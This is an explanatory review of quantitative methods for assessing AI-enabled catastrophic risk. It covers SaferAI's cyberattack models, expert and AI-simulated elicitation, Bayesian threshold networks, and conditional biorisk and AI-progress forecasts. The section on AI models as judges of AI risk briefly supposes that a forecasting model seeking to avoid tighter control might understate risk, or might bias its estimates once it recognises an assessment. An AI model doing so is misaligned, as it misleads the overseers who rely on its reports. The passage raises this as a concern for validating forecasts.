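The main argument for bands is that assessors don't have to claim knowledge that nobody has. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that people have trouble telling small probabilities apart, and that for the largest harms a rough figure is often enough to act on. A 1 in 10,000 chance of 500 million deaths means 50,000 expected deaths, and the case for prevention would hardly change if the true chance were half as large. Bands also make it practical to cover many kinds of harm, which the framework prioritizes over studying a few in depth. Governments already work this way. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which compares threats ranging from pandemics to cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood and impact.

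The bands are widest, in absolute terms, where a jump in capabilities would matter most. Pathways with a 10% and a 90% chance of success are both in band LL-8, so a jump that made an attack nine times as likely might not change its rating.

Converting bands into risk levels can also put scenarios in the wrong order. A 20% chance of 1,000 deaths (200 expected deaths) gets level 7, while a 1 in 2,000 chance of 100 million deaths (50,000 expected deaths) gets level 6. Deliberately giving catastrophes extra weight would not explain this order, because the scenario with the lower level is the more severe one.

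A single band can also hide the tail. In an example from Siu and colleagues, the frequency of core damage has a 90% range from one in a million to one in 10,000 a year. They assume a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, so the mean is 2.7 times the median. If the range covered a factor of 1,000, the mean would be about nine times the median, and an assessor who chose the middle of the range would underestimate the mean by almost a full band.

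A possible jump can make the distribution even lumpier. The three-step attack has a 0.1% chance on trend and a 51.2% chance after a jump, but the average of 5.2% falls in LL-7, which contains neither figure. The framework lets assessors give one scenario several ratings if it could happen in different ways, so they could rate the on-trend and jump cases separately. With a 10% chance of a jump, the route through the jump has a probability of 5.1% (LL-7) and the route without it 0.09% (LL-5). Separate ratings show where the risk comes from, but they require an estimate of the probability of a jump, which bottleneck analysis leaves out. A simulation with a full distribution for each step would preserve more information, if experts could supply the distributions.

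### Unfinished parts of the framework

Wisakanto and colleagues present the broad bands partly as a substitute for uncertainty figures that assessors would struggle to produce. By calling for protocols on capability jumps and research into formal error bars, they therefore admit that the substitute may not be enough. They also want better ways to calibrate expert judgement, such as applying the method to past cases and checking the results. Their proposed future work also includes Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks that link overlapping pathways.

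Risk experts who reviewed the framework liked how it breaks scenarios into steps, but asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin. The paper's spreadsheet was an early test version. In August 2025 the project's website, PRA for AI, still listed a detailed case study of an AI model among its upcoming features. The paper does not test whether separate teams would put the same scenario in the same band.

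## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack

SaferAI, which researches how to manage AI risk, asked cybersecurity experts for a distribution instead of a band at each step of an attack. Its December 2025 report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state's hackers. Each model estimates annual losses at three levels of AI capability. At the baseline level, AI gives attackers no real help. The 2025 level represents the best systems of October 2025. At the saturated level, an AI system reliably solves the tasks in two hacking benchmarks.

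### Four factors and a chain of steps

All nine models use the same product:

annual loss = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

SaferAI gives the most detail on ransomware attacks against small and medium-sized companies. Gangs of about ten people break in through a flaw in public-facing software, steal the company's data, encrypt its files and demand money. With the most likely baseline values, the calculation is

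10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Some of these inputs are themselves built from several rough estimates. To count the gangs, SaferAI started from about 700 groups and individuals carrying out ransomware attacks. It then estimated how many were gangs of this size, how many of those attacked such companies, how many both stole and encrypted data, and how many got in through software flaws. That left 10 gangs, with a range from 1 to 40. To check the baseline, SaferAI scaled up the implied ransom payments to cover all ransomware criminals. The result was about $600 million a year, fairly close to the $813 million that the research firm Chainalysis reported for 2024.

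Multiplying the success probabilities of the nine attack steps in this table gives the 6.4% overall chance of success. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. The last column gives the benchmark that SaferAI uses to estimate how AI changes each input.

| Input | Most likely baseline value | 5th to 95th percentile | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 10 | 1 to 40 | BountyBench |
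| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 75 to 500 | BountyBench |
| Step: get into the network | 60% | 25% to 90% | BountyBench |
| Step: run malicious code | 50% | 20% to 90% | BountyBench |
| Step: gain administrator rights | 70% | 25% to 90% | BountyBench |
| Step: explore the network | 85% | 70% to 95% | None |
| Step: move to other machines | 65% | 50% to 80% | Cybench |
| Step: collect data | 90% | 75% to 95% | None |
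| Step: keep remote control | 90% | 80% to 100% | None |
| Step: send the data out | 85% | 70% to 90% | None |
| Step: encrypt files and disable backups | 80% | 60% to 90% | Cybench |
| Damage: ransom, averaged over victims who pay and who don't | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 | Cybench |
| Damage: recovery | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million | Cybench |

Multiplying the steps is valid because SaferAI asks for conditional probabilities. If s₁ to s₉ are the steps and B is the level of AI, then

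P(success) = P(s₁ given B) × P(s₂ given s₁ and B) × … × P(s₉ given s₈ and B)

Each estimate assumes success only at the previous step, but an attack that gets that far must also have passed all the earlier ones. Making every estimate depend on B matters more for modelling a capability jump, because B is then a common cause that can change the estimates for several steps at once.

### From a benchmark task to a risk factor

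Cybench consists of about 40 problems from hacking competitions and measures the difficulty of each by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. BountyBench uses real software flaws that companies paid outsiders to find. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so SaferAI had an AI model rank the flaws in four ways and combined the rankings.

SaferAI then describes an AI system by the hardest task it can solve on each benchmark, and assumes it can also solve all the easier ones. For example, an expert might judge how likely a gang is to get into a company's network if the gang's AI can solve BountyBench tasks up to a certain difficulty. The human experts considered five tasks per benchmark. With ten inputs to estimate, each expert had to give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons.

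Real systems do not solve tasks in strict order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that SaferAI knew of was five solved tasks, which it had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 in difficulty. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so SaferAI treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. By this method, a system that solved only the hardest task would be treated as able to solve only the nine easiest. A narrow jump in ability on hard problems could therefore barely change the estimate.

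The benchmarks also sometimes match the inputs only loosely. Neither benchmark tests phishing or negotiation, and SaferAI concedes that the size of a ransom may have little to do with performance on either one. SaferAI's researchers told a commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of the project on the forum LessWrong, that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. They plan to add evidence from realistic simulated networks, incident reports and records of what AI systems did during tests.

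The 2025 level is also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, solved about 20% of Cybench, and later that year Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks it was given. The top score on BountyBench was 12.5%. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. For an attacker with unrestricted access to the best AI, the saturated level is probably now the better starting point.

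### One estimate on its way through the simulation

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each input and benchmark task, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and gave a second set of estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that they ask for ranges instead of point estimates because the effects of AI are so uncertain.

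Suppose, for illustration, that an expert's estimate for getting into the network is the same as the baseline: 60%, with a 90% range from 25% to 90%. SaferAI turns such an estimate into a beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values between 0 and 1. Its height at a probability p is proportional to

p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

Two parameters, a and b, set the curve's shape. With a = 4 and b = 3, the curve peaks at 60%, has an average of 57% and puts 90% of its weight between 27% and 85%. It can't match all three of the expert's numbers exactly, because it has only two parameters.

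The number of gangs can be more than 1, so SaferAI uses a PERT distribution for it, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum to a maximum. Its average is

(minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

For a best guess of 10 gangs with a 90% range from 1 to 40, a curve from 0 to 70 fits reasonably well. Its average is (0 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6, or about 18, almost twice the best guess.

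In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions and multiplies them. Repeating this 100,000 times gives a distribution of annual losses. Keeping each expert's answers together avoids the problem in Bates's survey, where mixing different people's answers lowered the average. Suppose one expert thinks that AI triples each of the four factors and another thinks it changes none of them. The first expert's answers multiply losses by 81 and the second's by 1, for an average of 41. If the simulation instead picked an expert at random for each factor, each factor would average 2, and losses would be multiplied by an average of only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16.

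This solves only half of the problem, because the simulation still draws each input independently from one expert's distributions. If an expert doubts whether benchmark skills carry over to real attacks, that doubt should affect several inputs at once. With independent draws, the simulation can assume that the skills carry over at one step but not at the next.

The simulation can give a very different result from multiplying the best guesses together. In the ransomware model at the 2025 level, the most likely values for the nine steps multiply to 11%, but the most common overall success rate in the simulation is 1.6%, because the distributions for several steps have long lower tails.

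### Human and simulated experts

Human experts estimated the effect of AI only for the ransomware attacks on smaller companies. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five specialists, including a malware engineer and an intelligence analyst. SaferAI also had these simulated experts repeat the ransomware estimates to compare their answers with the human experts' answers. A cybersecurity expert checked all the simulated estimates for implausible values.

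In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher at the 2025 level than at the baseline. Amateur phishing increased the most, because AI can write personalised emails and gather information about victims. No single factor explained the increases in every scenario, and the number of attempts was never the main factor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would also bring more risk of arrest.

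Estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts argued that current AI would hinder such skilled attackers, but part of the fall is an artefact of the ranges they gave. These were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which cut off its long upper tail. In the PERT example, an expert who kept the best guess of 10 gangs but made the range symmetrical would reduce the average from 18 to 10, a 45% fall.

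For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI published the simulated experts' results in full:

| Quantity | 2025 level: most likely (5th to 95th percentile) | Saturated level: most likely (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of gangs | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per gang per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
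| Annual loss | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The loss distributions mostly widen in dollars as AI improves, but not always in relative terms. In the table, the upper end of the range for annual losses is about 200 times the lower end at the 2025 level, but only about 100 times at the saturated level. The simulated experts were therefore more certain, in relative terms, about a hypothetical AI system than about existing ones.

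The human experts became less certain at higher levels of AI capability. Their distributions had heavier tails, and the average loss eventually exceeded at least three quarters of the results. On probabilities, the human and simulated experts agreed well, differing by no more than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. On quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. The total is the product of these quantities, so if the simulated experts gave half the human figure for each of gangs, attempts and damage, their total would be one eighth as large. In SaferAI's results, the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

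It is unclear which group is closer to the truth. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less help from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The humans made mistakes too, and one of them estimated that an input would be a third of its baseline value with AI. But eight of the nine models rely entirely on simulated experts for the effect of AI, and in the only direct comparison, the simulated experts gave much lower totals than the humans and did not reproduce the widening tail. A reader worried about a jump therefore has good reason to treat the simulated ranges as too narrow.

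### Adding a jump

In SaferAI's network, an analyst can represent a possible jump in capabilities by entering a probability distribution over a benchmark's levels instead of a single level. The network has no separate event for a jump. The report suggests using a distribution when analysts are unsure how capable AI is, or when attackers use several different systems.

The human experts' answers suggest that some inputs would change abruptly as AI becomes more capable. For getting into a network, they expected AI that solved only easy tasks to help little. Their estimates then rose sharply for more capable AI before levelling off. For encrypting files and disabling backups, their estimates also stayed flat at first and then rose steeply. A modest improvement on a benchmark could therefore have a large effect if it crossed a point where the estimates rise steeply.

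An analyst might weight the three levels for the coming year as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and the baseline row represents a year in which safeguards keep useful AI away from attackers.

| Level on both benchmarks | Probability | Expected annual loss | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 2025 | 70% | $200 million | $140 million |
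| Saturated | 20% | $800 million | $160 million |
| Total | 100% | | $305 million |

A forecast based only on the most likely level would be $200 million. The average is $305 million, and more than half of it comes from the saturated level, even though that level has only a 20% probability.

The calculation assumes both benchmarks are always at the same level, but in SaferAI's network they are separate starting points. Suppose each benchmark accounts for half of each change in losses, so that moving one of them from the 2025 level to the saturated level doubles losses and moving it to the baseline halves them. If the simulation draws the two levels independently, the average loss falls to $265 million and the chance of a year with $800 million in losses falls from 20% to 4%. An analyst can avoid this by adding one node for general AI capability, with arrows to both benchmarks.

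The weights have to come from outside SaferAI's models. The record of past jumps supports only a wide range for them, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with different weights. If the saturated level has a probability of 5% and the 2025 level 85%, the average is $215 million. If those probabilities are 40% and 50%, it is $425 million.

### Beyond the hardest task

A weighting can only spread probability over capability levels that the experts considered. The hardest Cybench task they judged ranks 38th of 42, and they considered no level beyond the hardest BountyBench task. The models therefore assign the same distributions to an AI system that can barely solve those tasks and one that far exceeds them. Any probability of a larger jump has to be assigned to the saturated level, so the estimate includes no extra losses from capabilities beyond it.

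Some steps do not respond to AI at any level. To save the experts' time, SaferAI did not ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. In the ransomware model there are four of these, and together they have a success rate of

0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.59

With these values, an attack would succeed only 59% of the time even if AI made the other five steps certain. That is still more than nine times the baseline rate, so the limit matters mainly for very large jumps in capability.

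The distributions are also bounded, so no draw from the PERT distribution in the earlier example can exceed 70 gangs, even if AI let thousands of unskilled people run such attacks. SaferAI chose bounded distributions because they rule out impossible values, such as a negative number of gangs or a probability above 100%. Probabilities do have a fixed upper limit, but the upper bound on the number of gangs or the amount of damage comes from fitting a curve to someone's estimated range, and a jump in capabilities could push the true value above it.

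SaferAI acknowledges that rare catastrophes may contribute much of the expected harm and that experts find them hard to include in a range for damage. Suppose one successful attack in 1,000 spread far beyond its target and cost $5 billion. This would add $5 million to the average damage per attack, about six times the $0.8 million in the baseline. SaferAI suggests modelling these catastrophes separately.

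If nobody carries out an attack today, its baseline is zero, and multiplying that by any amount of uplift still gives zero. SaferAI's example is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium processing plant. The analyst would have to estimate the number of attackers and attempts directly. SaferAI says that attacks nobody has yet imagined require a different kind of model.

### Independence, defenders and missing scenarios

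In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues published the criticisms that 22 experts had made of current AI risk models at a workshop. Several SaferAI researchers co-wrote the paper, and many of the criticisms apply to SaferAI's nine models.

The workshop paper finds that assuming independent inputs is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the links takes a lot of work, because five inputs form ten pairs that could be related and ten inputs form 45. SaferAI's researchers said in the LessWrong discussion that they could use copulas, which are functions that tie separate distributions together. They chose not to because experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, and bad estimates might do more harm than leaving the links out. Adding a single node for AI capability would take less work, but it would capture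 only the links that result from AI capability.

The models also leave out how defenders react. SaferAI assumes that attackers will adopt AI faster, but the workshop's participants noted that both sides keep changing tactics, even during a single attack. The LessWrong commenter expected strong effects in both directions, with profitable attacks attracting many more attackers and heavy losses pushing companies to improve their defences. Neither effect appears in a model where the number of attempts does not depend on how profitable earlier ones were.

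Jackson and colleagues also warn that models covering only some scenarios may in practice give lower bounds on total risk. For example, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by GovAI, an AI governance research institute, models AI helping attackers to build data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which spread on their own from computer to computer. None of SaferAI's nine scenarios covers such worms. A company can still use a lower bound to decide which defence to improve first, but not to show that total risk is acceptably low. However, the nine models do not give a strict lower bound, because ignoring better defences could make the estimates for the covered scenarios too high.

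### Checking the numbers

Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to predict have not happened, so the models cannot be compared with past events the way an insurer compares a flood model with records of past floods. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and incident reports rarely record whether attackers used AI. As criminals use AI more routinely, it will become harder to know what they could have done without it.

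Researchers can test some parts of a model. They can give novice hackers a task with and without AI and compare the difference in performance with the experts' estimates. They can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the conclusion changes. Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts ten times the baseline damage and annual losses do not change, the model needs correcting.

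The simulated experts are especially hard to validate. Jackson and colleagues call the problem circular, since the AI models that produce the estimates are built the same way as those being assessed. If future models recognise what an assessment is for, their estimates could become biased. Agreement with human experts would not validate the simulated ones, because there are no outcomes to check the human estimates against.

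The LessWrong commenter doubted whether splitting the problem into small questions helps. An expert asked directly for total annual losses can allow for defenders, new kinds of attack and government action, all of which SaferAI's calculation leaves out. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that broad ones lead them to imagine different scenarios. An explicit model also shows which inputs affect the risk most. The commenter answered that if experts agree on the details but not on the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combine the details, and the model hides that disagreement.

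The commenter is right that a distribution calculated with one model structure leaves out doubt about that structure. But other people can't tell from a direct estimate whether or where it accounts for a possible jump. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct ones to find where its models are unrealistic. A large gap between the two would be a useful warning, although it would not show which was wrong.

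### A network built around thresholds

Krystal Jackson and Deepika Raman, who co-wrote the workshop paper, had proposed an alternative with other colleagues in January 2026. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* starts from the limits that AI companies set for themselves, such as whether a model gives "significant assistance" to attackers. It criticises these limits for being vague and for treating a model as either safe or dangerous. A few are more exact, such as the AI company Magic's, which uses a tenfold reduction in the cost of an attack. Even so, a fixed limit does not show how likely a model is to have crossed it.

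The paper proposes Bayesian networks to estimate that probability. Analysts break a threshold down into variables and give each a small set of possible states. One variable might be the quality of the malicious code that an AI system writes, with "expert-level" as one of its states. SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but each follows a single attack from start to finish. The networks in the January proposal are instead meant to represent the wider system that determines whether AI has made a threat intolerable, and they can include defences as separate variables.

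It also gives updating a larger role. Data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse, so the network starts from experts' estimates. It weights each estimate by the expert's confidence, expressed as a number of imaginary past cases. Suppose an expert thinks an AI system has a 30% chance of writing expert-level malicious code, and this opinion counts as much as 10 cases. If the system then succeeds in 8 of 10 real tests, the new estimate is (3 + 8) / (10 + 10), or 55%. If the opinion counts as much as 90 cases, the new estimate is (27 + 8) / (90 + 10), or only 35%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that after a jump in capabilities, a confident earlier estimate can keep the result low until many new tests have come in.

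New evidence about one variable also changes the probability that AI has crossed the threshold. SaferAI's researchers designed a more limited network to calculate the overall chance of a successful attack. They say it cannot answer arbitrary questions, such as how success at one step changes the chance of success at another.

The January proposal has its own limits. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot directly represent attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other. It also needs many estimates. A variable that depends on five others, each with three states, needs a separate set of probabilities for each of 3⁵, or 243, combinations. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge both problems in the workshop paper and expect the field to need several models rather than a single best one. The January paper suggests starting with small or medium-sized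 networks for a few critical thresholds.

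## Biological risk forecasts that depend on what AI can do

SaferAI's experts judged each step of an attack at a given level of AI. Forecasters of biological risk often skip the steps and estimate how likely the final harm is if AI reaches a stated capability. This is a conditional forecast because it assumes that AI has reached the capability. How likely AI is to reach it is a separate forecast, and an analyst can correct either one without redoing the other.

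### Recombining the two forecasts

Let C be the event that AI reaches the capability by a certain date, and H the harm. Then

P(H) = P(C) × P(H given C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(H given not C)

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the capability is 5% likely, and that the annual probability of harm is 1.5% with it and 0.24% without it. The total is 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. The same formula can be written as

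P(H) = P(H given not C) + P(C) × [P(H given C) − P(H given not C)]

An error in P(C) changes the total by the size of the error times the gap between the two harm forecasts, which is 1.26 percentage points here. If the capability was really 50% likely, the total should have been 0.87%. If AI already had it, the total should have been 1.5%, five times the estimate, even though both harm forecasts were right. If a capability barely changes the risk, even a very inaccurate forecast of its arrival has little effect on the total.

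Errors in P(H given C), the forecast of harm if the capability exists, matter more as the capability becomes more likely. If the capability has a 5% chance of existing, doubling P(H given C) from 1.5% to 3% raises the total probability of harm only from about 0.3% to 0.38%. Once the capability exists, the same change doubles the total.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate the probability of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do, including that it had achieved certain test results by early 2026.

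| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. A separate model from GovAI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, draws on historical cases as well as expert judgement. In this model, the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enables more science graduates to make pathogens.

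The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it has 279 questions, most with images, about laboratory methods and failed experiments, and it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The institute surveyed participants between December 2024 and February 2025, TIME reported. Most did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. In April 2025 the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, found that OpenAI's o3 already matched that team. AI had probably also reached another listed capability, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

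The low baseline is consistent with the late expected date. Anyone who answered both 0.3% and 1.5% must have thought the capability at most 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already contributes 0.3%. The two medians may come from different people, so this limit is only approximate for the group. An analyst who now sets P(C) to 100% gets 1.5%, which matches TIME's headline that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely.

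That update may be too large. A conditional forecast averages over the different ways the condition could come true. An expert who expected AI to match virologists after 2030, and was asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, may have pictured a general jump in capabilities. Suppose this expert thought an early pass was equally likely to come from such a jump, with an annual risk of 2.6%, or from a test that was easier than it looked, with an annual risk of 0.4%. The expert's conditional forecast would be the average, 1.5%. If the test then turns out to have been easy, the expert's risk estimate should be 0.4%.

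A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make the full update. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report forecasts from 77 superforecasters and specialists surveyed by the institute months after the o3 result. Their median probability for a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage now also counted. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different and some people in the second may not have known about o3. The institute planned to survey the original participants again, which would be a better check.

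The forecast of 0.4% with safeguards also assumes that companies keep the weights of frontier models private and stop users from getting around their safety training. It further assumes that major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, which TIME noted was not a legal requirement at the time. Together these measures would remove about 90% of the added risk. If they were only 50% likely to be in place, the forecast would be about 0.8%. A capability jump would increase the danger and also make the safeguards less likely to be in place, because governments would have less time to pass the laws.

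### Help in the laboratory

Answering questions about virology is a long way from growing a virus. Active Site, a nonprofit, ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

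| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. Forecasters had underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory. An analyst who responded to the first error by raising every forecast of AI's capabilities would have made the second error worse.

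Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how the risk of an outbreak would change with the results of future trials. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, and to 1.3% if half the novices with AI succeeded. These conditions are closer to the harm than a written test is, so forecasters have to guess less about how the capability would lead to an attack. After learning the actual results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their risk forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. This group's median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

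The trial is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. No one has yet repeated the trial to test these forecasts.

### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Repeating a survey of experts takes months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is a dashboard that uses AI models to update its forecasts every week. Each model searches the web, chooses what to read, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The institute uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family, and publishes the median of their forecasts. At launch in September 2026, the four models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and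 Opus 5.

The dashboard covers human-caused epidemics and cyberattacks, but its main forecasts concern catastrophes that kill at least 10% of the world's population. The launch post, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), compares them with the answers of the institute's panel of human experts to a similar question:

| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
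|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The AI models put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, compared with 4.2% for the experts. AI accounted for a larger share of that risk in the models' forecasts than in the experts'. The models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

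To connect risk to capabilities, each model first forecasts the highest score any AI system will have on the Epoch Capabilities Index in six months. The median forecast for March 10, 2027 was 176, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. Each model then forecasts the risk again, assuming a score higher or lower than its median. When the models assumed their own 75th-percentile score, the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

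The unconditional forecast is an average of the faster and slower branches, so if the faster branch is above it, the slower one must be below it. If the 75th percentile roughly represents the faster half of outcomes, the slower half must have a factor of about 0.58, which gives a risk of 0.27%. A catastrophe would then be about 2.4 times as likely with faster progress as with slower progress.

The figure of 1.42 is well below the fivefold rise in the biological study, but the condition in that study was more surprising, because most of the experts expected it to be met only years later. A 75th-percentile score would reflect six months of good but ordinary AI progress, with a one in four chance of an even higher score, so the 1.42 does not describe a jump. If the forecast scores followed a bell curve and risk rose with them in a straight line, a 99th-percentile score would bring the risk by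 2030 to about 1.2%. But the three-step attack shows that risk can rise much faster than capability. The dashboard would be more useful for studying jumps if the models also forecast the risk at their 95th- and 99th-percentile scores.

### AI models as judges of AI risk

There is now good evidence that AI models can forecast ordinary events. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, an AI model reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant. The gap had been about 20 points a year earlier.

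It is much less clear that this skill carries over to forecasting catastrophes. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of the benchmark's questions concern weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps AI. Jackson and colleagues add that the benchmark has not yet covered the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. As with SaferAI's simulated experts, there are no outcomes to check the answers against.

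The four AI models also provide less evidence than four independent forecasters would, because two companies built all of them and they have access to the same sources, including the human forecasts the institute compares them with. If the models share an error, taking the median will not remove it. A model with the goal of avoiding tighter control would also have a reason to understate the risk, and testing its accuracy on football forecasts would not reveal this.

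A jump in capabilities would also change the forecasters, since the newest and most capable models replace older ones in the ensemble. Opus 5's and GPT-6 Astra's estimates of the risk by 2050 differed by a factor of five, so replacing a single model could move the median even if nothing in the world had changed. Continuing to collect forecasts from the outgoing models for a few weeks after each replacement would show how much of a change in the median comes from new information and how much from new forecasters.

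AI models have not been good at forecasting AI either. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI seems to have solved one in September.

### The record of forecasts about AI

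In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd writes about AI and also takes part in the institute's expert panel. Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, followed by AI experts. Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, since things they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

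Some of the misses were very large. From August 2025, Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he assumed a pace halfway between the old and new trends, but the new trend continued. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as tiny, when early in a benchmark's life doublings are a better measure of progress than percentage points. If the trend holds, the next two doublings take the score to 8% and then 16%.

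Epoch AI's review of a survey of 421 people shows that underestimation was not universal. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports median forecasts for five benchmarks, made about a year ahead:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
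| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

Half of these respondents expected AI to surpass human workers at every task by 2030, so as a group they expected faster progress than most experts. Even so, they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high in 2025, and OpenAI raised it that year.

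If most errors go in one direction, widening a forecast around the same central date corrects only part of the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that experts expect a dangerous capability in six years, with a 90% range from two to 18, and that the annual risk is again 1.5% with the capability and 0.24% without it:

| Forecast of the capability's arrival | Median (90% range) | Chance within two years | Annual risk after two years |
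|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 6 years (2 to 18) | 5% | 0.30% |
| Widened | 6 years (1 to 36) | 16% | 0.44% |
| Shifted earlier | 3 years (1 to 9) | 27% | 0.58% |
| Shifted and widened | 3 years (0.5 to 18) | 36% | 0.69% |

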